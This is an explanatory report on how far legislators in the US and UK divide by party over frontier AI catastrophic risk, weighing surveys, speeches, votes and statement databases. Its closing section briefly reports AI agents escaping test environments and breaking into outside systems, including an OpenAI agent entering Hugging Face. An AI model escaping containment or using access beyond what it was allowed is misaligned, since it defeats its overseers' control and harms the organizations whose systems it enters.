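# Political parties and frontier AI risk: how far legislators divide by party

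## What is a party difference on AI risk, and how is it measured?

Since about 2023, legislators in many countries have argued over whether the most capable artificial intelligence systems could cause a catastrophe, and whether to legislate before one happens. A party difference on AI risk exists when members of one party tend to answer these questions differently from members of another. Its size depends a great deal on the question asked, and on whether researchers measure private answers, speeches or votes.

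### Frontier AI and catastrophic risk

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and, by extension, the companies that build them. "General-purpose" means that a single model can write software, answer medical questions and draft a speech, unlike a chess program, which can only play chess. The best-known definition comes from the UK government, which hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in 2023. The definition covers highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models".

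The frontier moves under that definition, and a model can drop behind it within months. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also defines frontier AI by capability, with no fixed threshold of computing power. Lawmakers usually want a test that a company can check in advance, so California's frontier AI law (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025) applies to models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Some people reject the term altogether. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists, alongside the official definitions, the view that "frontier AI" is hype that draws attention away from actual harms and towards doomsday scenarios. A legislator who holds this view may dismiss catastrophic risk and still want very strict rules for AI companies.

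Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes mass death, loss of human control or damage of similar scale, including human extinction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by a team of experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with nobody having a clear way to regain it. The California law is more concrete. It covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage, if the cause is a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. An earlier California State Assembly analysis of the bill put the threshold at more than 100 people, so the number was a political choice.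 Both thresholds are far below extinction, so a legislator can vote for a law on "catastrophic risk" and still think that talk of human extinction is nonsense.

People often use "concern about AI" to cover catastrophic risk along with other subjects of legislation, such as lost jobs, biased hiring software, chatbots that harm children, and data centres that push up electricity bills. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts job losses in a separate category from weapons and loss of control, and leaves bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects out of its scope. Combining these issues makes party differences on catastrophic risk harder to measure, because several of them already have a party history of their own. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) describes two Colorado bills that had nothing to do with catastrophic risk. A 2021 bill on AI and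 discrimination in insurance passed on a party-line vote, but a bill restricting facial recognition a year later won Republican votes, including some from vocal opponents of the insurance bill.

### Four things to disagree about

Even when legislators are discussing only catastrophic risk, they can disagree about whether the risk is real, how much it matters compared with a legislature's other work, whether government should regulate, and which tool it should use. The choice of tool is often between hard governance (binding rules with enforcement) and soft governance (notices, voluntary standards and light oversight).

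Here is an invented country with two parties of 100 members each. The figures are the number of members who say yes.

| Question | Party A | Party B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could frontier AI cause a catastrophe? | 70 | 66 | 4 |
| Is this among the ten most important issues? | 55 | 52 | 3 |
| Should government regulate the companies? | 80 | 55 | 25 |
| Should they need a licence, with fines for breaches? | 68 | 21 | 47 |

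A pollster who asks 200 legislators only about the danger will report that the parties agree, but a journalist who watches the same legislators reject the licensing bill will report that they are sharply divided. Most members of Party B take the danger seriously, but they may oppose licences because they think that licences protect large companies from small rivals, that a foreign competitor will go ahead anyway, or that no agency has the staff to judge a model.

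More members of Party A want regulation (80) than believe in a catastrophe (70) because people can support regulation for other reasons. When Idaho regulated the software that helps judges decide whom to release before trial, one of the bill's main backers was the American Bail Coalition, a trade group for bail insurers. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff explain that the software threatened the insurers' business. A legislator's vote for or against regulation therefore doesn't show whether they believe the technology is dangerous.

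The invented figures are plausible. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, a 2025 survey by Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, found that party shaped officials' views on policy more strongly than it shaped their expectations of what AI would do.

### Gaps, polarization and members with no opinion

The party gap, shown in the last column of the table, is the difference in percentage points between the shares of two parties' members who give the same answer. Polarization is a stronger condition, in which most members of one party hold one position and most members of the other hold the opposite one. The invented parties are polarized on licences, since 68 of 100 members in one party say yes and 79 of 100 in the other do not. They have a gap of 25 points on regulation in general but are not polarized, because majorities in both say yes.

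The same thing happened in surveys by Hatz and colleagues. In 2022, 75% of the Democrats and 43% of the Republicans surveyed agreed that government should regulate AI, a gap of 32 points. In a new sample in 2023, the figures were 84% and 68%, so the gap halved and majorities of both parties agreed. The 2022 result is weaker evidence of polarization than it looks, because the Republicans who did not agree included people who picked the neutral answer. Hatz and colleagues call these party differences "polarization", which is common usage but suggests that the parties take opposite sides when they differ only in degree.

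Political scientists disagree about what "polarization" means. Some use it to describe a change in the whole population rather than the parties, in which the middle shrinks and the extremes grow. Stanford Magazine's *Polarization Is Not the Problem* compares this to a bell-shaped curve turning into a U. *The Political Parties Have Sorted*, a Hoover Institution essay by the political scientist Morris Fiorina, distinguishes this from sorting, in which liberals gather in one party and conservatives in the other while the overall spread of opinion stays the same. Sorting can widen a party gap on AI without anyone changing their mind about AI, for example if members who favour regulation leave one party or lose their seats in it.

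The measured gap between parties can also mislead when few members have thought about the subject. Suppose 80 of the 100 members in each party have no view on frontier AI and answer at random, half yes and half no. Of the 20 who do have a view, Party A splits 15 to 5 in favour of a bill and Party B splits 15 to 5 against. Measured support is then 55% in Party A and 45% in Party B, a gap of 10 points, but the gap among members with a view is 50 points. As other members learn their party's position, the measured gap can grow quickly even though the committed members have not changed their views.

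About half of the officials in the survey by Hatz and colleagues felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, and roughly a quarter answered "I don't know" when asked how it would affect the chance of a war between great powers. The results also depend on how the analyst treats the "don't knows". Hatz and colleagues counted them as neutral in their main analysis. When they instead treated them as missing and estimated the likely answers, 21 more statistical relationships became significant (across all the traits they studied, not only party). Jacobson and colleagues use the term "pseudo-consensus" for agreement that comes from vagueness, as when both parties vote for a mild notice requirement, one because it hopes to add stronger rules later and the other because it hopes to prevent them.

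### Surveys, speeches and votes

Evidence about what legislators think comes in three main forms, and each tends to go wrong in its own way.

Confidential surveys come closest to measuring what legislators believe, because members have little reason to perform when their names aren't attached to their answers. But very few respond. Jacobson and colleagues emailed 7,355 American state legislators in December 2021 and heard from 129 offices, a response rate of about 2%, which they describe as typical. Nobody from California or Texas took part. Republicans made up 65% of the sample but 54% of all state legislators. This imbalance has little effect on comparisons between parties, but it would skew any figure for legislators as a whole. A bigger concern is that the few who reply may be the ones with an interest in AI, and weighting by party or sex can't correct for that.

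Small samples also make party differences hard to detect. With about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, chance alone can move the measured gap by around 18 percentage points in either direction, so there may be a moderate difference between the parties even when a survey of this size finds no significant one.

**Public statements** are plentiful and attributed to individual members, so a researcher can compare one member with another. But politicians speak to persuade an audience. In Idaho, supporters of the bill on pretrial software first argued in committee that such tools were opaque and could hide racial bias. Opponents disputed the bias. The Republican sponsor, Representative Chaney, and his allies then argued only for transparency, Chaney agreed to amend the bill, and the legislature passed it unanimously. Someone who read only the later speeches would conclude that the bill's backers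 had never cared much about bias, which may be true of some of them. The speeches show which argument worked with that audience, and they leave out every member who said nothing.

**Roll-call votes** record each legislator's choice by name. They have real consequences and cover nearly everyone, but leaders decide what comes to a vote. Cox and McCubbins (2005), in *Setting the Agenda*, argue that the majority party in the US House of Representatives has used this power since 1890 to keep bills it dislikes off the floor. In a hypothetical chamber of 200, the majority party has 120 seats. Fifty of its members and all 80 members of the minority support an AI licensing bill, which would pass by 130 to 70. The other 70 members of the majority party oppose it, so their leaders never schedule a vote, and the voting record doesn't show the bill's cross-party support.

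Party leaders do not control the outcome of every vote. In the Texas legislature, where Republicans hold both chambers, the political scientists Shor and Kistner found that about 1 in 20 roll calls passed over the opposition of most Republicans. Researchers also commonly drop lopsided votes, where fewer than 10% of members are on the losing side, when they map legislators' positions, because these votes provide little information about where each member stands. That is sensible for mapping, but it would be a mistake when measuring how far parties divide over AI, because it would exclude the unanimous Idaho vote.

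### Party labels, and the effect of holding office

In the United States, "conservative" now means Republican for most purposes. Third Way, a centre-left American think tank, sees virtually no ideological overlap left between the parties in Congress. In Britain, "Conservative" is the name of a party, and in continental Europe the term includes Christian democrats, many of whom are more comfortable with regulating business than most Republicans are.

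In the United States, "progressive" usually refers to the left wing of the Democratic Party, and sometimes to Democrats in general. In Britain, Labour, Liberal Democrat and Green politicians all claim the label. In continental Europe, it mostly covers social democrats, greens and parties further left, though some pro-market liberals also use it.

"Labour" describes a party with roots in the trade unions, like the British Labour Party and, broadly, the social democratic parties of continental Europe. The United States has no large labour party, and its unions work mainly through the Democrats. Union ties give labour parties an obvious reason to care about AI's effect on jobs, but we can infer little from this about their views on catastrophic risk.

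A vote that appears to split left from right may instead reflect who holds power. Hix and Noury (2016), in *Government-opposition or left-right?*, studied roll calls in 16 legislatures and found that in most institutional settings the split between government and opposition drove voting more than left-right positions did. Members of a governing party have reasons to vote together, because the party can promote loyal members to ministerial jobs and, in a parliamentary system, losing a confidence vote can bring the government down. The opposition also has a reason to stay united, because if all its members commit to voting no, the government may have to offer a milder bill to win. Dewan and Spirling treat this pattern as a central regularity of Westminster-style parliaments. So when a left-wing opposition votes against a right-wing government's AI bill, it may object to the bill itself, or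 it may be voting no just because it is in opposition.

Hix and Noury could not separate the effects of ideology and of being in power on voting in the US House, because with only two parties both divide members in the same way. Countries where the governing arrangement changes are more informative. Czech parties voted largely by left-right position between 1998 and 2002, when a minority government had to find partners bill by bill, and the pattern shifted once a majority coalition took over. The equivalent test for AI is to follow one party from opposition into office. If it calls for binding rules on frontier developers in opposition but delays them in government, ideology is a poor explanation for either position.

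## What do legislators of different parties say about AI risk in surveys?

When surveyed in private, Democratic and Republican officials in the US give fairly similar answers about the harm AI could do, but they disagree much more about how government should respond. The main evidence comes from a survey of state legislators and a larger survey of local officials. Both are more than three years old, and neither gives figures by party on human extinction or loss of control of AI. A 2023 poll of British MPs and some recent polls of congressional staff add a little more evidence.

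### State legislators before ChatGPT

Jacobson and colleagues gathered their 129 responses in late 2021 and early 2022, most of a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The questionnaire took three to five minutes, and staff could fill it in for a legislator. It began by defining AI, with spam filters, photo recognition and skin cancer diagnosis as examples, so most respondents probably had fairly ordinary software in mind.

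Nearly all respondents (96%) said that AI needs careful management. Few people would disagree with that, so their answers to another question are more useful. Asked to choose between starting to regulate now and waiting until people know more, 65% chose to start now, with no significant difference between the parties. The table gives the share of each party that chose a given answer, for the questions where Jacobson and colleagues report figures for both parties.

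| Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% | 6 |
| I would support a data-privacy law | 70% | 61% | 9 |
| Risks outweigh benefits in content recommendations | 53% | 48% | 5 |
| Risks outweigh benefits in self-driving cars | 28% | 31% | −3 |
| Risks outweigh benefits in automating jobs | 30% | 18% | 12 |
| Risks outweigh benefits in police use | 51% | 18% | 33 |
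| Risks outweigh benefits in autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% | 36 |
| Government should regulate AI formally | 67% | 38% | 29 |

The last row is about hard governance, meaning formal rules. The other two choices were soft governance, which 53% of Republicans chose, and self-regulation by industry, which 8% chose. Most Democrats wanted hard governance and most Republicans did not, which meets the definition of polarization. But a third of Democrats preferred soft governance and more than a third of Republicans preferred hard governance, so party was a poor predictor of an individual legislator's answer.

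Some Republicans who wanted to "start regulating" at once must have had something lighter than formal regulation in mind. Across the whole sample, 65% chose to start now. Even if every Democrat and independent did so, about 45% of Republicans must have as well, but only 38% of Republicans favoured formal rules.

Republicans were also about 31 percentage points less likely to support a law increasing the government's own expertise in AI. This matters for frontier AI because an agency without technical staff can't check what a company says about its models. But legislators were shown a list and ticked every law they would support, so some who left this one blank may have been indifferent rather than opposed. On the same list, 45% ticked a law requiring companies to assess the risks of certain AI products, with no significant difference between the parties. This is the item on the list closest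 to the duties that later laws put on frontier developers.

The large gaps on policing and weapons probably have a lot to do with legislators' long-held views about the police and the military. The policing question mentioned civil rights groups' warning that predictive software increases arrests in minority neighbourhoods. The weapons question set the safety of American troops against the danger of a reckless arms race. A legislator could answer either one without having any particular opinion on AI.

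Republicans and Democrats also ranked seven sources of advice on AI policy differently. Republicans placed private companies one standard deviation higher than Democrats did, while Democrats gave more weight to international bodies. On ethical and social questions, however, both parties ranked academic researchers second on average. The parties may therefore differ less in their response to a warning about AI from a university than to the same warning from the United Nations.

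Jacobson and colleagues then analyzed 12 of the questions using principal component analysis, which finds the main dimensions along which people's answers vary together. The largest dimension, which accounted for 54% of the variation, ran from enthusiasm for innovation to concern for ethics and regulation, and had little to do with party. A second dimension, which accounted for 21%, reflected party and a preference for listening to the public. The analysis includes only the 91 legislators who answered all 12 questions, but if the result holds up, the biggest disagreement about AI at the time was within both parties.

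### How much can 129 answers show?

It's tempting to read the six-point gap on social and ethical risks as proof that the parties agree. A sample this small can't prove that. A different set of about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans would have given somewhat different percentages. The standard error measures how much the gap would typically vary from one such sample to another. For a difference between two proportions, p₁ and p₂, in groups of size n₁ and n₂, the formula is:

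SE = √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ]

Putting in the figures for this question gives:

SE = √[ (0.76 × 0.24)/43 + (0.70 × 0.30)/84 ] = √(0.00424 + 0.00250) ≈ 0.082

The measured gap is 6 percentage points, with a standard error of about 8.2 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 16 points, on each side of that gap, so it runs from about −10 to +22. If researchers repeated the survey many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true gap.

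The survey results are consistent with anything from Republican legislators being 10 points more worried than Democrats to Democrats being 22 points more worried than Republicans. The gap is not statistically significant, because this interval includes zero, but the survey can't rule out a gap of 20 points, which would matter a great deal in politics. The true uncertainty is larger than the interval shows. Not everyone answered every question, and if only 91 people had answered this one, with the same party balance, the margin of error would grow from 16 points to about 19. The margin is also calculated as if the sample were random, and a sample with a 2% response rate is far from random.

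The same calculation gives an interval of about 12 to 46 points for formal regulation and 19 to 53 for autonomous weapons. Both intervals exclude zero, so the parties very probably did differ on these questions, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

It is harder to tell whether party mattered more for regulation than for concern about risk. The party gap was 29 points on regulation and 6 points on concern, a difference of 23 points. If answers to the two questions were unrelated, the margin of error on that difference would be about 24 points, so the confidence interval would just include zero. The real margin is probably smaller, because legislators who worry about AI's risks are more likely to favour formal rules. This survey alone gives only moderate support to the idea that the parties agree about the risks but disagree about how to address them.

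A survey would need about 325 legislators from each party, or roughly five times as many people as responded to Jacobson and colleagues, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 10 points between the parties (for example, 75% against 65%).

### Local officials in 2022 and 2023

Hatz and colleagues had a sample of that size, though it consisted of local officials, who have less power. CivicPulse, a non-profit that polls American officials, surveyed 524 elected members of county, city and township governments in spring 2022 and a fresh sample of 504 a year later. The two samples included 371 Democrats and 582 Republicans. Those totals include independents who leaned towards a party or described themselves as liberal or conservative, which may make the parties look a little closer than their committed members are.

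Between the two surveys, support for government regulation of AI rose in both parties, and the gap between them halved from 32 points to 16. ChatGPT came out during that time, and Hatz and colleagues think its release is a likely cause, though they can't rule out others.

The evidence that the parties converged is a little weaker than it looks. The gap narrowed by 16 points, with a margin of error of about 11 points. But the narrowing was not statistically significant when Hatz and colleagues ran a regression, which compares officials of different parties while holding traits such as age, sex and education equal. The regression used the whole five-point answer scale and adjusted for the large number of comparisons. Support among Democrats also had less room to rise because it started at 75%. The evidence that support rose across the whole sample is stronger.

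The regression also makes it possible to compare the parties' expectations about AI with their views on policy. In the table below, each figure is the average Republican answer minus the average Democratic answer in 2022, on a scale from −2 to 2. (The published coefficients are half as large, because the model counts independents as a halfway point between the parties.)

| Question | Republican minus Democratic average | 95% interval |
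|---|---|---|
| AI will raise the chance of a great-power war | −0.02 | −0.21 to 0.16 |
| AI will increase misinformation | 0.09 | −0.14 to 0.31 |
| AI will improve quality of life | −0.32 | −0.53 to −0.12 |
| AI will improve physical health | −0.36 | −0.56 to −0.17 |
| Rules should ensure that AI in use is safe, robust and fair | −0.61 | −0.89 to −0.34 |
| Government should regulate AI | −0.73 | −0.95 to −0.50 |
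| A universal basic income would be beneficial | −1.72 | −2.03 to −1.41 |

The parties differed significantly on only two of the 17 questions about AI's effects, those on health and quality of life, and Republicans were more pessimistic on both. The parties gave almost identical answers about war between great powers. The sample is large enough that the confidence interval for that question rules out an average difference of much more than a fifth of a point on a five-point scale.

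Officials' party made a significant difference to their support for regulation in general and for 13 of the 15 specific proposals. The exceptions were stricter data-privacy rules and a ban on police use of facial recognition. Hatz and colleagues conclude from this that party shapes what officials want done about AI more than what they expect from it.

There are two reasons to suspect that the contrast is exaggerated. One is the choice of proposals. The widest party differences were over a universal basic income, corporate taxes, wage subsidies and the social safety net, which the parties were fighting over long before anyone worried about AI. But the difference on rules for safe, robust and fair AI is also larger than any difference on expected effects. (It's a pity that the question put safety and fairness together. An official worried about dangerous systems might still dislike rules on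 fairness, and the combined answer can't show this.)

Scoring "I don't know" answers as neutral pulls both parties' averages towards the middle on the questions about AI's effects. If a quarter of each party answered this way, the difference among the rest would be about a third larger than the measured one. On war, the measured difference was only 0.02, and a third more than that is still close to zero, so the scoring can't explain why the parties looked so similar.

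The conclusion holds up fairly well for local officials in those years. Republicans expected about as much harm from AI as Democrats did, and slightly more in some areas, which is evidence against the idea that they resisted regulation because they thought AI was harmless. Their reluctance probably came from their general view of government, which they would apply to any new industry.

Despite the party difference, 72% of officials across both parties thought that regulation to ensure safe, robust and fair AI would be good for the country. But most local officials did not expect to make decisions about AI in the next few years, and Hatz and colleagues warn against applying their results to state or federal politicians. Local officials can endorse such rules without facing lobbyists, party whips or a vote on a bill.

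### British MPs in 2023

In Britain, the polling company YouGov surveyed 108 MPs between 3 and 31 May 2023 for Appraise, a network of people working on AI policy. According to Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023), 44% felt optimistic about AI, but only 23% felt they understood what it meant for citizens and society. The technology news site DIGIT reports that 27% were more pessimistic than optimistic, and that 63% did not expect AI's effects to be spread fairly across society, while 9% did.

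The party figures in the press come from a May 2023 poll question about regulators. The Conservative government of the time planned to leave AI to existing regulators instead of creating a new one. UKTN's *Just 6% of MPs trust regulators to govern AI, survey finds* reports that 7% of Conservative MPs and 6% of Labour MPs thought those regulators had the skills to govern AI. UKTN describes Labour as "even more sceptical", but the difference is meaningless because the percentages represent only about four Conservative and two Labour MPs. These counts assume a sample of about 60 Conservative and 32 Labour MPs, as the party numbers in YouGov's *MPs survey June 2023* (2023), a separate poll a month later, suggest.

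Few Conservatives had confidence in their own government's plan, but that doesn't mean the two parties wanted the same thing. MPs who doubted the regulators might have wanted a powerful new agency, or they might have wanted to leave AI companies alone. Their answers also don't show how dangerous they thought AI was. The topics Appraise lists include jobs, fairness, disinformation and the speed of development, but not extinction or loss of control.

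### Congressional staff in 2025 and 2026

The recent American polls mostly cover the staff who advise members of Congress and draft their bills. CNCT Capitol Pulse, a survey of congressional aides, asked who should regulate AI. According to HillFaith's *HILL STAFF VIEWS*, an undated report on a website for congressional staff, 96% of Democratic aides and 77% of Republican aides chose government. The other 23% of Republican aides chose private industry, whereas only 8% of Republican state legislators favoured self-regulation. But the state legislators could also choose light government oversight, and most of them did. The aides had to choose between government and industry, so the 77% probably includes many who would oppose strict rules.

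The poll's figures also need some caution, partly because HillFaith gives no sample size. It reports 86% support for government overall, but 88% among aides over 30 and 94% among younger ones. The overall figure can't be lower than both unless many aides gave no age.

Another Capitol Pulse question was about preemption, meaning a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject. President Donald Trump was pushing for such a law on AI. Another edition of HillFaith's *HILL STAFF VIEWS* reports that 57.5% of Republican aides and 57% of Democratic aides supported a combination of federal and state rules, while 37% of all aides wanted federal rules only. Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) repeated the result in February. Although the result comes without a sample size, it suggests that many Republican aides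 disagreed with a Republican president on a question that was already in the news. But "a combination" could mean anything from strong state safety laws to a nearly complete federal takeover with a few exceptions.

A better-documented poll by the Washington newsletter Punchbowl News is less informative about opinion. *The Canvass Capitol Hill November 2025 Edition* (2025) surveyed 41 senior Democratic staffers and 44 senior Republican staffers. Among Democrats, 11% thought Congress was likely to override state AI rules in 2026, compared with 38% of Republicans, but a staffer can expect a law to pass while opposing it. In *The Canvass Capitol Hill April Edition* (2026), 5% of Democratic and 18% of Republican staffers expected a federal AI framework to pass. Republicans, whose party controlled Congress, were also more hopeful about the Farm Bill, cryptocurrency legislation and online protections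 for children, by wider margins than on AI. The gap on AI therefore seems to reflect the majority party's greater confidence in getting anything passed.

The consultancy Penta Group ran a much larger survey, of 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff, according to Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026). The published results cover policymakers' use of AI but not their views on its dangers. 27% said that AI informs their views on a topic, up from 17% in 2025.

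### Extinction, loss of control and the age of the evidence

None of these surveys provides a party breakdown on whether AI could cause human extinction or escape human control. The closest questions are the one for state legislators about autonomous weapons, where the party gap was 36 points, and the one for local officials about great-power war, where it was close to zero. The legislators were judging a military technology, while the local officials were predicting an outcome. A question about losing control of AI would also call for a prediction, so a small party gap seems more likely, though this is a guess.

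The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, asked about loss of control over AI in a 2026 survey of 111 national security professionals. Its report *AI and the Future of National Security* describes them as current and former officials, military officers and outside experts. In the institute's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, 61% put the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the highest level they would accept while continuing to pursue American leadership in AI. There is clearly serious concern in these circles, but the respondents were not a sample of legislators, so we can't use their answers to compare Republican and Democratic members of Congress.

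Even that survey quickly became outdated. Its lead author, Mariami Tkeshelashvili, said that several loss-of-control incidents involving frontier models happened after it closed and would surely have affected the answers. The older surveys are much more outdated. Republican support for regulation differed by 25 points between two samples of local officials taken a year apart, so a figure from 2023 is a weak guide to opinion in late 2026.

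Many of the legislators have also been replaced. The state legislators in the sample had served an average of five and a half years when they answered, nearly five years ago. In Britain, the July 2024 general election replaced about half of all MPs and moved Labour from opposition into government.

The American surveys of legislators and local officials also took place under Joe Biden, a Democrat. A Republican asked in 2023 whether "government" should regulate AI may have pictured Biden's officials doing it. With Trump in the White House, the same Republican might answer differently, and so might a Democrat.

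The parties may no longer share the same expectations about AI, because predictions can divide by party once people connect them with a president's record. In Punchbowl's November 2025 poll, for example, 45% of Republican staffers and no Democratic staffers expected the economy to be stronger in a year.

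## What do members of the US Congress say in public about AI risk?

In public, Republicans and Democrats in Congress differ sharply over how enthusiastic to be about AI and how much to regulate it. They differ less over whether AI could cause a catastrophe, although most members who warn loudly about one are Democrats. Two attempts in 2026 to classify everyone in Congress showed very different party splits, mainly because they measured different things. Both came before September 2026, when Anthropic researchers publicly warned of human extinction and many more members spoke up.

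### Critics and enthusiasts

In June 2026 Anusha Mathur, an assistant editor at the Washington news outlet NOTUS, built a database of members' public statements on AI and the AI bills they had proposed. She classed members as critical, positive or mixed. Members were usually classed as critical if they had spoken sceptically about AI or sponsored a bill for stronger safeguards, such as the GUARDRAILS Act, which would protect states' power to regulate AI. They were usually classed as positive if they had argued for deregulation to help AI grow. Mathur's example is Senator Mike Lee, a Utah Republican who wrote an article calling for easier permits for AI infrastructure.

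Mathur found enough material to place 256 of the 535 members. Nearly 70% of the Republicans were positive and less than 15% were critical. Nearly 60% of the Democrats were critical and less than 15% were positive. By this measure, the parties were polarized in the strict sense.

A simple way to judge the strength of this pattern is to ask how often you could guess a member's camp from their party. The table treats "nearly 70%" as 70%, "nearly 60%" as 60% and "less than 15%" as 15%, so its figures are slightly too high. It leaves out the three independents. (Mathur's party counts add up to 255, not 256, which makes no real difference.)

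| Guess | Right among 134 Democrats | Right among 118 Republicans | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is positive | 20 | 83 | 41% |
| Everyone is critical | 80 | 18 | 39% |
| Democrats are critical, Republicans are positive | 80 | 83 | 65% |

Guessing a member's camp from their party is right about 65% of the time, compared with about 40% for the best guess that ignores party. Using party cuts the number of wrong guesses by 40%, from 149 to 89. Most of the remaining errors come from members in the mixed camp.

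These percentages cover only members with something on record. Mathur did not place about 280 members, including more than 100 from each party. If "no clear position" counted as a fourth camp, it would have been the largest in both parties in mid-2026, and knowing a member's party would not improve a guess about their camp. The unplaced members might well divide like their colleagues if pressed for an answer.

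Mathur also emailed every member to ask whether they agreed with their placement. Ten gave interviews and 38 sent statements. Her first version listed a dozen more Democrats as critical, but their press aides objected that the label was an oversimplification. Representative Dave Min, a California Democrat, had said at a roundtable that without better preparation for AI, "I fear that we're going to have a revolution on our hands." After the email, his office sent a statement that praised AI's "tremendous innovation" before raising safety and jobs, and Mathur moved him to mixed. Only one Republican office asked for a change, from mixed to positive.

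Without these replies, the dozen would still have been classed as critical. About 69% of Democrats would then have been critical, almost the same as the share of Republicans who were positive, and guessing a member's view from their party would have been right 69% of the time. The final figures therefore partly reflect how the offices that answered want their members to look. Many Democrats evidently don't want to look hostile to AI, for reasons that include campaign money and competition with China.

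Mathur's three camps are of limited use for studying catastrophic risk, because a member could land in any of them without ever having mentioned it. Her example of a sceptical statement, from Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, is about privacy. Representative Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, complained to her about concentrated wealth, the cost of data centres and chatbots that say dangerous things to children. Sponsoring a bill could also decide a member's placement, so "critical" partly means "wants more regulation". Mathur calls her method "inherently subjective" and notes that few members support or oppose AI unconditionally.

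### Scoring statements with language models

A project from January 2026 asked more directly what members believe. For a few hundred dollars, its author had one language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, search the web for every member's public statements on AI. Another model, GPT-4o, then scored each member on three things:

- how seriously they take artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans at nearly all intellectual tasks
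- how worried they are about existential risk
- how far competition with China drives their views

The scoring instructions for existential risk reserved the top of the scale for politicians who think AI endangers humanity, "not just the US". This was meant to separate fear of extinction from fear of losing to China. On the China scale, a score of 0 meant the member did not mention China or consider it relevant, 50 meant China was one motive among several, and 100 meant it was the only one. The author plotted the scores against members' left-right positions, as estimated by GovTrack, a website that tracks Congress.

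The search found no substantial statement from 151 members, and the plots leave them out. Among the rest, few took human-level AI very seriously, and the parties did not obviously differ on this. The plot for existential risk also looked mostly like noise, although a majority of the most worried members were Democrats. Most members talked about China, and the most conservative were more likely to talk only about China.

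The author named 21 members who take human-level AI seriously and briefly noted whether each also worries about safety. Counting those notes by party shows where the parties start to differ.

| | Democrats and Bernie Sanders | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Take human-level AI seriously | 11 | 10 |
| Also worry about safety, at least somewhat | 10 | 4 |

Sanders is an independent senator from Vermont who sits with the Democrats. The Democratic list also includes Representative Brad Sherman of California, who has compared humanity's prospects alongside a more intelligent species to those of the Neanderthals. Counting four Republicans is generous. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri and Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas are clear cases, but Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota talks about people using AI to create pandemics rather than about losing control of it, and the evidence for Representative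 Dan Crenshaw of Texas is a podcast he recorded in 2023. The other six Republicans expect very powerful AI but mostly worry that China will build it first.

Some of these judgments are debatable, and reclassifying two or three people would change the table a good deal. Representative Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, is on the list for saying that AI will probably be among the century's most consequential technologies, but many people believe that without expecting human-level AI. Representative Bruce Westerman, an Arkansas Republican, said humankind might have been better off if nobody had discovered AI. He sounds at least as worried as some of the Democrats, but according to the note on him, he is not necessarily concerned about safety.

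The scores for Congress as a whole have similar problems. The author checked some and found them reasonable but noisy, and also found at least one small error in the quotations. A low score could also mean that a member had either dismissed the danger or never talked about it.

Noise in the scores makes real party differences look smaller. Suppose r is the true correlation between ideology and worry about extinction, and only a share q of the variation in the worry scores reflects real differences between members. If the errors are random and the ideology scores are accurate, the plot will show a correlation of about r × √q. With r = 0.4 and q = 0.5, that is 0.4 × 0.71, or about 0.28, which is easy to miss in a scatter plot. The author judged the plots by eye, so "no obvious split" doesn't rule out a moderate one. The plots also faintly hinted at a U shape, with more worry at both ends of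 the political spectrum than in the middle, though the author didn't take this very seriously. If that pattern is real, ideology affects how worried members are, but not in a way that matches party neatly.

### Attitudes to AI and beliefs about its dangers

The two projects' results can both be correct, even if Congress did not polarize between January and June, because they measured different views. Mathur asked whether members were for or against AI and whether they wanted to restrain it. The January project covered how powerful members expected AI to become and whether they thought it might destroy humanity.

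Landsman criticises AI over data centres and chatbots, but those complaints would score zero on a scale of concern about extinction. Westerman expressed regret that AI was discovered, then added that "the cat's out of the bag" and that the race was on. Someone with that view can be gloomy about the technology and still want to build it as fast as possible.

Confidential surveys of state and local officials also found that the parties differed more over regulation than over what they expected AI to do. Seeing this pattern in public statements too makes it more credible, because members speaking in public have much stronger reasons to stick to their party's position than officials answering confidentially. But the January evidence on catastrophe came from only a handful of members, because so few had mentioned it.

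### The September 2026 warnings

Many more members have spoken since then. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic later said its models had also got out of test environments and into other organizations' systems. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic, wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who still worked there, agreed and put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10%, according to Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (2026).

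Andrew Solender of Axios reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026) that dozens of members, mostly Democrats with a handful of Republicans, called for urgent action within days. Courtney Rozen of Reuters noted that the reaction was broader than after earlier warnings from AI company staff and included lawmakers who rarely say much about AI policy.

Some Democrats warned of catastrophe in plain terms. Representative Sam Liccardo of California drafted a letter urging House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Louisiana Republican, to recall the House because of the "catastrophic risk posed by advanced artificial intelligence". In it, he imagined children reading a "post-apocalyptic history" of Congress's failure to act (Solender, 2026, *Scoop*). Sanders announced a bill to ban "systems that humanity cannot fully control" (Office of Sen. Sanders). His co-sponsor, the Texas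 Democrat Greg Casar, said superintelligence could kill Americans.

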